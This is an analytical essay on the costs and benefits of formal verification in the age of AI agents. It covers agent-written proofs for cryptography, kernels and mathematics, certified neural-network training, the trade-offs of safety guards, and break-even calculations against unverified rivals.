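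Philipp found errors of this kind in working code. An agent writing FrodoKEM, an encryption method with several security levels, always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the lowest level. In a program for the SSH protocol, another agent swapped two inputs to the formula for the encryption keys. Both programs passed every proof because the proofs showed only that the code wouldn't crash, overflow or read unset memory. Published test values exposed the FrodoKEM error, and the SSH error showed up when an independent SSH program couldn't read the first encrypted message.

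*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this review by letting an agent prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that two specifications contradict each other. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. It can't expose a specification that is too weak, because such a specification can still be satisfied.

De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. This should work well for sorting or compression, but not for diagnosing skin moles.

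### Benchmark scores

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, mostly for programs of under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, both rely on an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof steps. Some tasks came from *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean problems for which a model originally had to write the specification as well as the code and proof, but in the vericoding tests the models were given the specification.

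| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model | Verina tasks solved by at least one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 46.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 25.4% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they were rising quickly even at the time. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that needed only a proof, the best score was 68% in June 2024, and a single model reached 89% a little over a year later.

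Vero, from August 2026, is much closer to real software. Ye and colleagues, some of whom had built *VERINA*, adapted 43 real code repositories into Lean projects with 2,705 specifications. An agent had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Its failures were concentrated in 16 repositories, where groups of specifications depended on the same few invariants that it never found. If the failures had been independent, it would have had about a 0.02% chance of proving all 63 specifications in an average repository. The unproved 13% may include the property that the customer wants, and proving it may take a new idea rather than a few more attempts, so a project with 87% of its specifications proved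 may still be far from finished.

The results fit the earlier finding from Isabelle that proofs grow with the number of definitions behind a statement. Bursuc and colleagues found that a specification's length in characters poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. In Vero, by contrast, the other runs proved at least 80% of the specifications that needed no intermediate theorems, but only 39% to 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

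Agents sometimes made the proof easier by writing simpler code. In five cases this let them prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which offset some of the saving in labour.

### Large proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians have given agents much longer than ninety minutes. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

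One researcher gave the agents occasional instructions about what to prove next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The effort succeeded after the agents moved to a platform that kept a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on.

In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had produced a second proof in 28.7 hours. This time nobody steered them and they had only general tools, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The first run produced about 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write, and the second about 2 billion. At the $40 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output would cost about $240,000 for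 the first run and $80,000 for the second, not counting the cost of the text the agents read.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents to a complete Lean proof in 24 days. People did more than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the initial plan given to the agents. If all 31 worked on all 24 days, they spent 3.4 person-years, counting 220 working days as a year and leaving out earlier preparation.

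| Project | Time | Lines of proof | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat, first run | 11 days | 13 million | Occasional direction from one researcher |
| Fermat, second run | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | 60 statements, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | A plan, and direction from a team |

The ability to organise a very long proof should carry over to software. Vero's agents failed mainly because they didn't build up shared lemmas, and the Fermat agents had a similar problem until they got a shared record of the project. This suggests that agents would finish some of the 16 unfinished repositories if they were better organised and ran for longer.

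Two advantages of the mathematical projects don't carry over to verifying software. First, the agents could follow proofs that people had already written. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, whereas few programs come with even an informal argument for why they are correct.

Second, the mathematicians already had their specification. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library. Axiom's team found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments for the classification, but it could look for other arguments because the statement it had to prove was already known. When a product's proof fails, the team often has to work out whether the code or the specification is wrong. If it's the specification, somebody has to decide what the customer needs.

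### Working software

The best comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it at MIT with Claude Code agents in 102 days, including building their proof framework (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). They found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it.

If the two authors worked on nothing else, they spent 204 person-days and verified about 33 lines per person-day. The seL4 team verified 1.9, not counting the time it spent designing and writing the kernel. By this measure, the agents made verification about 17 times more productive. The estimate excludes the cost of running the agents, and the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, the boot code and power failures, but not confidentiality, which the seL4 team proved.

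The MIT project also weakens the earlier advice that a company must design its product for proof from the start. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the existing kernel, which wasn't designed for verification, with only bug fixes and a few other minor changes. Agents can apparently handle awkward code that people would have found too tedious to verify. Nobody had to read the proof, which came to 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel.

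People still did much of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The final theorem guarantees, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of several listed errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it does print.

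Philipp's project is smaller, but Philipp recorded the hours and money spent on it. Two encryption methods and a prototype SSH program took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks that a junior developer needed for a comparable program and proof. That is a 40-fold saving in working time, or about 20-fold after counting review and the time spent writing reusable instructions for the agents. It is a single comparison, and Philipp calls it illustrative. Most of the project, including FrodoKEM, has only a proof that it won't fail while running. Nobody measured how long an agent would have taken to write FrodoKEM without a proof, as an unverified competitor would.

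De Moura gives the example of zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and proved that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold for a program that copies its input unchanged. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like zlib is that it passed the existing test suite.

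### Will verification become ordinary?

Kleppmann expects AI to automate proof writing fully within a few years. He thinks AI-generated code will create demand for proofs, because a proof would let people use the code without reviewing it. He expects engineering culture to be the remaining obstacle. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's, so removing the need for these experts would matter a lot even if their time were cheap.

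De Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in its success, goes further and argues that verification will speed up development. A company that writes low-level code for a new AI chip may spend months testing and qualifying it. De Moura thinks this might take hours if AI could deliver the code with a proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a similar claim from experience. Its author directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends, and within weeks had designed a neural-network chip with machine-checked proofs and submitted it for manufacture. The author concludes that AI's output is usable at that speed only because it is checked, though AI hasn't by itself reduced the work needed to trust a proof.

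*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives a concrete version of this argument. An engineer would read a 25-line specification instead of an agent's code, and the checker would verify that the code meets the specification. The paper assumes that human review is now the bottleneck. Philipp's experience suggests that the engineer would still need to run tests, at least to find out whether the specification left something out.

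Most of the replies concern specification. In *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, Congdon (2025) accepts much of Kleppmann's case and builds on it. In evakhoury's (2025) forum thread *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the user joegibbs objects that people don't know exactly what they want, so a verified program can still be useless. He adds that fewer people can read a formal specification than can write code. That is true today but may not be a lasting obstacle, since reading a specification is much easier to learn than writing one. His first objection is harder to answer, because somebody still has to choose a specification even if AI drafts ten and explains each in plain English.

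De Moura also argues that verified components can be combined safely, so their advantage over tested software grows with the size of the system. A commenter in regulator's forum thread about the essay calls this a mistake. If two components are each proven to work when they have 600 megabytes of memory to themselves, and a developer puts both on a machine with one gigabyte, the system can fail even though both proofs are valid. De Moura's claim holds only if the shared specification covers every way the parts can affect each other, including through memory and time.

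For software with a clear job, such as compression, cryptography or a kernel, the 2026 projects support Kleppmann and de Moura, and some of what they predicted has already happened. A verified guard or output checker is software of this kind. These projects provide much less evidence about tools whose main job is a judgement that nobody can specify.

### When the rival gets cheaper too

AI also writes ordinary code faster, which lowers the cost of building unverified products. Whether this cancels the advantage verified tools gain from AI-written proofs depends on what the buyer compares.

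Suppose the dosing tool's unverified rival costs £1 million to develop, with £300,000 for code and £700,000 for testing and review. The verified tool costs that plus £400,000 for specification and £1.6 million for proof. As before, each licence prevents a £5,000 loss to the hospital but adds £1,000 in maintenance, lost performance and delay. That leaves £4,000 per licence to cover the extra £2 million in development costs.

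| What AI changes | Rival | Verified tool | Difference | Ratio | Licences to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | £1,000,000 | £3,000,000 | £2,000,000 | 3 | 500 |
| Every cost falls tenfold | £100,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 | 3 | 50 |
| Every cost except specification falls tenfold | £100,000 | £660,000 | £560,000 | 6.6 | 140 |
| Code and proof fall tenfold, and the proof replaces 80% of testing and review | £730,000 | £730,000 | £0 | 1 | Any number |

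The hospital compares a difference in pounds with a loss in pounds. If every cost falls tenfold, the verified tool is still three times as expensive to develop, but it needs only a tenth of the customers. Even if specification stays just as expensive and the ratio of development costs more than doubles, the number of licences needed falls from 500 to 140.

The ratio matters more to the developer. With £660,000, a developer could build one verified tool, six unverified ones, or one unverified tool with £560,000 left for features and sales. A small company that has to raise money before it sells anything may choose the unverified product even though the verified one would eventually pay for itself.

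The difference disappears only when

> testing and review saved ≥ cost of specification + cost of proof

Kleppmann and de Moura have this situation in mind, where people remain the expensive part of checking ordinary code and a proof replaces most of their work. That's plausible for a translator from C to Rust, because the specification covers nearly everything the customer cares about. It isn't plausible for the dosing tool, because a proof of the dose cap replaces very little of the work of testing whether the doses below it are right.

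AI may also reduce the rival's errors. If better automatic testing cut the expected loss from £50,000 to £5,000 per licence, the cap would save the hospital only £500. That is less than the £1,000 of other costs, so the verified tool would never break even, however cheap its proof. For security software, AI may instead increase the expected loss. Philipp points out that AI models already find exploitable weaknesses, so a bug that nobody would have noticed five years ago is now more likely to cause a loss.

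Cheaper proofs also change which verified tool is worth building. With 500 licences, the simple cap just broke even, while the more detailed dosing guard, which needed £8 million of proof labour, lost £3.5 million. If AI cuts the cost of proof labour to a twentieth, the simple cap makes a profit of £1.9 million and the detailed guard £4.1 million. The detailed guard is then the right choice unless its specification costs over £2.2 million more.

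## Measuring the performance given up for a proof

The dosing example allowed £500 per licence for lost performance and delay together. Whether that is realistic depends on what the proof covers. Once a checker has accepted a proof about ordinary code, the developer ships only the program, so any loss of speed comes from choices that made the proof easier. A proof about a neural network usually needs a specially trained network, which gives more wrong answers. Guards and output checkers do not change the model, but they sometimes block a good action or discard a correct answer.

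A fair measurement gives both products the same task and hardware, and compares the verified product with the best unverified rival the buyer could actually use. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks, is a good model for the first two conditions. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each team picks a computer from a short list of similarly priced cloud machines and fixes its program's settings before the organisers publish the final tests. Choosing the rival is harder, and the choice can change whether the verified product shows a loss or a gain in performance.

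### A verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. Its developers have proved that those instructions behave as the C code prescribes. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports 42,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and about three person-years of work. The compiler's own algorithms make up 14% of the lines, and proof makes up 76%. That is about nine lines of compiler per person-day, compared with two or three for seL4. By the time of Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), the project had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years.

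Leroy compared CompCert with GCC, a free and widely used compiler that lets the user choose how much to optimise a program for speed. He ran a small set of test programs on a PowerPC processor. The programs compiled by CompCert ran 7% slower than those compiled at GCC's first optimisation level and 12% slower than those at its second, but more than twice as fast as those GCC compiled with optimisation switched off.

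The gap has stayed about the same. According to CompCert's current manual, programs it compiles for a 64-bit ARM processor run at about 90% of the speed of those compiled with GCC 11 at its first optimisation level. Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, compared a version of CompCert with extra optimisations against GCC's second level. On one small ARM processor, CompCert's programs took 10% more cycles on average, but the difference ranged from 23% fewer to 87% more. A buyer should therefore time the program it wants to run. CompCert does especially badly on matrix calculations because it doesn't optimise loops. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix calculations, so CompCert would be a poor choice for compiling the network but a much better one for its guard.

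A 10% slowdown is usually acceptable in a guard. Suppose a network takes 100 milliseconds to propose an action and an unverified guard takes one millisecond to check it. If the verified guard is 10% slower, the customer waits 101.1 milliseconds instead of 101.

*Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) explains that makers of aircraft software often switch off almost all of a compiler's optimisations, because that makes it easier to show regulators that the output is right. For these buyers, code compiled this way is the right baseline, rather than GCC at full speed, and CompCert's code runs roughly twice as fast as that baseline. The same paper notes that CompCert's moderate optimisation puts off makers of less critical devices, who can simply use GCC.

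The proof does seem to have improved reliability. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and checked whether any compiler's output differed from the others. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, GCC's main free competitor. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

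Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too, but in different places from those in the other compilers. Six wrong-code bugs came from the unverified part that reads and simplifies the C program. In another case, the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert generated an invalid instruction, which a later step caught. After the developers fixed these problems and extended the proof, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding any more wrong-code bugs. They never found the optimisation errors in CompCert that they found in all the other compilers.

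That was a strong result in 2011, but rival compilers improved. GCC, LLVM's C compiler and CompCert each later compiled a million random programs without a detected error. Choosing CompCert today would therefore avoid fewer errors than the 2011 figures suggest, at least on the kinds of program that Csmith generates.

### When the verified code is faster

Fiat Cryptography, a project at MIT, generates code for the arithmetic behind encrypted web connections. This arithmetic uses numbers about 255 bits long, but a processor handles 64 bits at a time, so programmers often split each number into five 51-bit pieces and store each piece in its own 64-bit word. The 13 spare bits save time by letting the program do several additions before it carries anything from one piece to the next. But if the program skips too many carries, a piece overflows and the answer is wrong, perhaps for so few inputs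 that no test will ever find one.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, wrote general versions of these tricks and proved them correct for every suitable choice of number and word size. A verified compiler then fills in the particular sizes. It also calculates the range of every intermediate result, which is used both to prove that nothing overflows and to save time by choosing the smallest word that is certain to hold each result.

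They timed the central operation of X25519, a common method for agreeing on an encryption key, on one Intel processor:

| Program | Written in | Proof | Processor cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLHFR | Assembly | None | 121,444 |
| amd64-64 | Assembly | Arithmetic only | 151,586 |
| Fiat Cryptography | Generated C | Arithmetic | 152,195 |
| sandy2x | Assembly | None | 154,313 |
| HACL* | Generated C | Yes | 154,982 |
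| donna64 | C | None | 168,502 |

Fiat Cryptography's verified code took 10% fewer cycles than donna64, the best-known fast version in C, and 25% more than OLHFR, which experts wrote directly in the processor's instructions. The right comparison depends on where the software has to run. Software for many kinds of processor needs C, and the verified code was faster than the best-known C version. A company that cares about only one processor and can afford an expert would lose a fifth of the speed by using the verified code instead.

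Google replaced existing specialised code in BoringSSL, its encryption library, with the generated code. Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of the secure connections opened by web browsers used it in 2020, largely because of Chrome. In a later talk, *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, the developers put the share at probably over 95%. Few browser users can have noticed any loss of performance.

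However, this speed depends on an ordinary C compiler, whose correctness is assumed. *The Last Mile* (2019) makes the same point about HACL*, another verified library: its C code can match the fastest unverified C if an unverified compiler translates it. Using the verified compiler CompCert instead would extend the proof to the processor's instructions but lose some of the speed. More recent work on Fiat Cryptography avoids this choice. A program tries random changes to the instructions, times each version on the real processor and keeps the fast ones. A verified checker then confirms that the result still computes the right function; without that proof, randomly altered encryption code would be too risky to use. The resulting code is significantly faster than what GCC produces.

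Amazon had a similar motive. Its cloud business checks about a billion requests per second against customers' rules about who may use their data. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they replaced the program that makes these decisions. The old Java program had been in use for about a decade, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complicated optimisation was safe to release.

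One task of this program is to match names against patterns such as "photo-*.jpg", where the star can stand for any text. The team's specification is a few lines long. At each star, it tries two possibilities: the star stands for nothing more, or it absorbs one more character. The specification is easy to understand, but the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. The team therefore wrote a faster version, whose running time grows only with the square of the length, and proved that both always give the same result. About half of the faster version's 220 lines exist only for the prover, and the compiler deletes them.

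The verified program went into service in early 2024 and cut the average time per decision by 65% compared with the old program. Slow requests sped up even more. On four busy services, the time that only one request in a thousand exceeds fell by 85%. While testing on real requests, the team kept finding ways to save time, proved each change correct and released it in the next round of tests. The tests detected no wrong decisions caused by these optimisations.

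This is good evidence that a verified program can be fast, but it doesn't measure the effect of the proof. The comparison was with a ten-year-old program, and an unverified replacement would probably have been faster too if a team had spent four years on it. The standard compiler for Dafny, the language of the proof, also produced slow Java that was hard to read, so Amazon's team wrote its own compiler. Compilation took a third of the project's effort. In the break-even condition, this extra work raised F to keep Q down.

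This explanation fits the slower verified systems. seL4 and IronFleet's replication system lost speed mainly because each further optimisation needed more proof work than their teams could take on. AI agents greatly reduce the human effort needed for proofs, so verification should slow ordinary code less. But that isn't guaranteed, because an agent that has to deliver a proof may choose simpler, slower code, as some did in Vero.

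### Proving something about a network

Amazon could optimise its program because it had a simple specification to compare it with. A neural network that labels images has no such specification, so engineers usually settle for proving that its labels are stable. A tiny network is enough to show how such a proof works. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and a score s:

> h₁ = max(0, x − 2)
>
> h₂ = max(0, x − 3)
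>
> s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The operation max(0, ·), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network labels a mole harmless whenever s is positive. The camera measures x = 3, which gives s = 1.5. The engineer wants to prove that the label is the same for every x from 2 to 4.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. If x is between 2 and 4, then h₁ is between 0 and 2, and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The lowest possible score is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Since this range includes negative numbers, the proof fails.

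But the label is stable, because the true score never falls below 0.5. The method went wrong by combining the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = 2, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 4, even though no single input produces both.

For a layer with many neurons, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the calculation in terms of the centre and the width of each range. With weights W, biases b, centres c and half-widths r, the layer's output has

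> centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. In the example, the two hidden ranges have centres 1 and 0.5 and half-widths 1 and 0.5. The output's centre is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its half-width is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which again gives −0.5 to 2.5. This takes only about twice as much work as running the network, but dropping the minus signs prevents errors in the ranges from cancelling out, so the bounds usually get looser with every layer.

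A verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem at x = 3, where the second neuron switches on:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Score s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The score is positive in both cases, so the label is stable. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Real verifiers compute tighter bounds than simple ranges, which lets them rule out most cases early, and they split into cases only when they have to.

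Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. A stronger claim, that every exact verifier must take exponential time on the hardest networks, relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) points out that the exact verifiers in use today can still take exponential time. The refutation therefore doesn't help a buyer yet, but it removes a reason for thinking that much better verifiers are impossible.

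The largest network in the 2025 VNN-COMP was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. Even a small language model has more than ten times as many. Four of the seven tools in the final ranking entered the VGG-16 benchmark. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method for larger networks, but that method gives only a probabilistic guarantee. In the competition, a tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Some teams have dealt with the floating-point problem that made the dosing program unsafe. For example, PyRAT, which came third, produces bounds that allow for rounding errors.

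A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, however. Melis and colleagues gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds per image on an existing seven-layer network trained to resist attacks, and it failed on all of the first ten images. They then trained another network of the same size to be easier to verify, and the verifier could prove stability for most of the images it labelled correctly.

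### What certified training costs

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make the network resistant to tampering, the developer would like to reduce the loss on the worst image within the allowed change, but finding that image exactly is too slow, so developers use one of two substitutes. Adversarial training searches for a bad image and trains on it, but the search may miss the worst image and so underestimate the worst loss. Certified training uses interval bounds, which overestimate the worst loss.

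The best current methods mix them:

> loss = (1 − α) × loss on the attack found + α × loss from the interval bounds

A larger α pushes the network towards weights that keep the bounds tight, which makes the network easier to verify but less able to fit the data. Melis and colleagues found that as they reduced α, ordinary accuracy kept improving, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Surprisingly, training with more precise bounds gives worse results, probably because those bounds make the loss harder to reduce smoothly.

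The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually allow every value to change by up to 2 or up to 8. An ordinary, moderate-sized network labels about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but a good attack can fool it on nearly all of them. Certified accuracy counts only labels that are correct and proven stable. The other networks in the table come from Melis and colleagues' June 2026 comparison.

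| Network | Allowed change | Correct on untouched images | Correct under known attacks | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 8 | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 8 | 54.8% | Not given | 40.4% |

Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracy in their comparison for a change of 2. CC-Dist gets 81.6% of untouched images right and has a certified accuracy of 64.6%. For a change of 8, SortNet leads, and it isn't a ReLU network. Its design guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. If the top label's score leads by more than twice the allowed change, no other label can overtake it, and the proof takes almost no computation. *Learning Better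 Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of this type as the unquestioned leaders for a change of 8.

So compared with an ordinary network, the verified one makes about four times as many mistakes on untouched images when the allowed change is 2, and about nine times as many when it is 8. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often somebody tampers with the images. Let t be the share of images that an attacker has altered, and assume that every attack fools the ordinary network. For a change of 2, the verified network gives more correct answers if

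> 79.2(1 − t) + 65.1t > 95(1 − t)

which holds when t is above about 20%. For a change of 8, the same calculation with SortNet gives about 50%. Few people tamper with photographs of moles. A filter for banned images may face that much tampering, but its attackers can also crop or rotate a picture, which changes many colour values by far more than 8, and the proof says nothing about that.

The adversarially trained network is a stronger unverified rival than the ordinary one. It beats the verified network both on untouched images and under every attack that Melis and colleagues tried, but somebody may invent a better attack. If half of the images were attacked, the verified network would be more accurate overall only if a new method cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy on those images from 72.4% to below about 56%. New attacks have done this to other defences. A buyer who can't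 replace a network quickly might give up nine points of accuracy on untouched images to rule that out, but most buyers probably wouldn't.

Certified networks lose much less accuracy on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, with a moderate allowed change, AD-CERT classifies 99.3% of untouched images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 98.5%. The adversarially trained network classifies 99.5% of untouched images correctly, so AD-CERT makes about one extra mistake per 500 images. Verifiers are also getting better at checking the certificates that Ammann wants to train alongside controllers. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, reports that a new technique cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. A small controller with a well-chosen certificate is therefore a more promising product than a verified image classifier.

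### Over-cautious guards

A guard lowers performance by blocking good actions. In the Simplex architecture, described earlier, an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simple controller could still bring the machine to safety. The more pessimistic the guard's assumptions are, the more often the simple controller takes over unnecessarily.

Consider a warehouse cart with a top speed of 3 metres per second. A neural network steers it, and the simple controller does nothing but brake. Every tenth of a second, the guard checks whether the cart could still stop in time if the network stayed in charge until the next check. In that tenth of a second the cart travels up to 0.3 metres. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a then takes another v²/2a. The guard must therefore start braking when the distance to an obstacle falls to

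> 0.3 + v²/2a

On a dry floor the cart brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 metres. On a wet floor it brakes at only 1.5, and the distance is 3.3 metres. If the guard can't detect whether the floor is wet, a valid proof has to assume that it is. The guard then brakes two metres earlier than necessary whenever the floor is dry. If the network tends to drive within two metres of a shelf before turning, the guard will block that turn every time, even though the network would have made it safely.

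A sensor for wet floors would solve most of this, but the proof would then have to assume that the sensor works, and the specification would get longer. The developer could also train the network with the guard switched on, so that it learns to turn earlier. The guard would then intervene less often, but some of the loss would remain because the cart would still have to take a longer path.

A useful measure is f, the share of good actions that the guard wrongly overrides. A developer can estimate it before letting the guard override anything, by recording what the guard would have blocked while the network stays in control under the usual supervision. Someone then has to judge which of those actions were dangerous, for example by replaying them in a simulator or asking a pharmacist to review a sample of doses. Amazon did something similar with its authorization program. Throughout 2023 it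 ran the new version beside the old one, compared their decisions on real requests and corrected the specification when they differed.

If a customer's tool proposes N good actions over the life of its licence, and each wrong override costs w, the loss is

> Q = N × f × w

Suppose the dosing tool makes 100,000 good proposals, and each wrong override takes £2 of a pharmacist's time. As before, the guard saves the hospital £5,000 and costs £500 to maintain, and the seller has to recover £2 million. Leaving out the cost of delay gives these results:

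| Good doses wrongly blocked | Loss per licence | Licences to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | £500 | 500 |
| 1% | £2,000 | 800 |
| 2% | £4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2.25% or more | £4,500 or more | Never |

A fixed cap on doses might never block a good one, if 50 milligrams really is too much for everybody. The more detailed guard is more likely to block good doses, because it has to assume the worst when a patient's record has no kidney test, and hospital records are often incomplete. The resulting calls to the pharmacy could cancel out its larger benefit.

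Even when a guard has a low f, most of the actions it blocks will be good ones, because dangerous actions are rare. If one proposed dose in 10,000 is dangerous, 100,000 proposals will include about 10 dangerous doses. A guard that blocks all of those and 1% of the good doses will also make about 1,000 mistaken blocks. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will want a way to switch the guard off, and the proof protects no one while the guard is off.

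### Correct answers without a certificate

A checked-output tool can also reject good work, though for some tasks this never happens. To choose which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, CompCert uses an unverified method and then checks the result with a small verified program. The program checks three simple conditions, such as that two values needed at the same time never share a slot, and accepts every result that meets them. The developer can therefore make the method as sophisticated as they like without the checker rejecting good answers. A tool that proposes timetables would have the same advantage.

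Other tasks can't have a perfect checker. Leroy points out that no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a checker that never accepts a wrong translation must sometimes reject a right one. The translator from C to Rust may therefore write a correct Rust program and fail to find the proof. Leroy also notes that a compiler that always fails to produce code would still meet the definition of a verified compiler, so a buyer has to ask how often the tool delivers an answer as well as whether its answers are correct.

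Let r be the share of tasks for which the model's answer is right, and p the share of those right answers for which it finds a proof in time. The tool delivers an answer for a share rp of the tasks and loses r(1 − p) that were right. If a person does the remaining work at a cost of w per task, and an undetected wrong answer costs h, the buyer should prefer the checked tool, before counting its price, when

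> (1 − rp) × w < (1 − r) × h

For example, suppose a company wants to translate 1,000 functions, and the model gets 95% of them right and finds proofs for 90% of those. A tool that delivers only translations with proofs delivers 855. Programmers have to do the other 145, although the model got 95 of them right. At £100 each, this costs £14,500. The unverified translator delivers all 1,000, of which 50 are wrong. The verified tool is the better choice if a wrong translation costs the company more than £290 on average, allowing for those its usual tests catch. If the model found proofs for only 60% of its correct translations, programmers would have to do 430, and the threshold would rise to £860.

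Both figures look low for code that handles passwords or payments, and high for a program that somebody runs once. The developer can raise p by giving the model more time to search for a proof. But the checker can't distinguish a right answer whose proof is hard to find from a wrong one that has no proof, so the customer would also wait longer for the 50 wrong translations.

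## Counting delay and upkeep against rivals that keep improving

The comparisons so far put a finished verified tool beside its rival at a single point in time. But the rival's maker may release several new versions while engineers are still working on the proof. This delay is the term D in the break-even condition. After launch, both products keep changing, and any change to the verified one may break its proof. Proof upkeep, the work of repairing specifications and proofs after such changes, adds to the seller's costs and so to the price difference.

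### What the rival gains during a proof

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. On average, that price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

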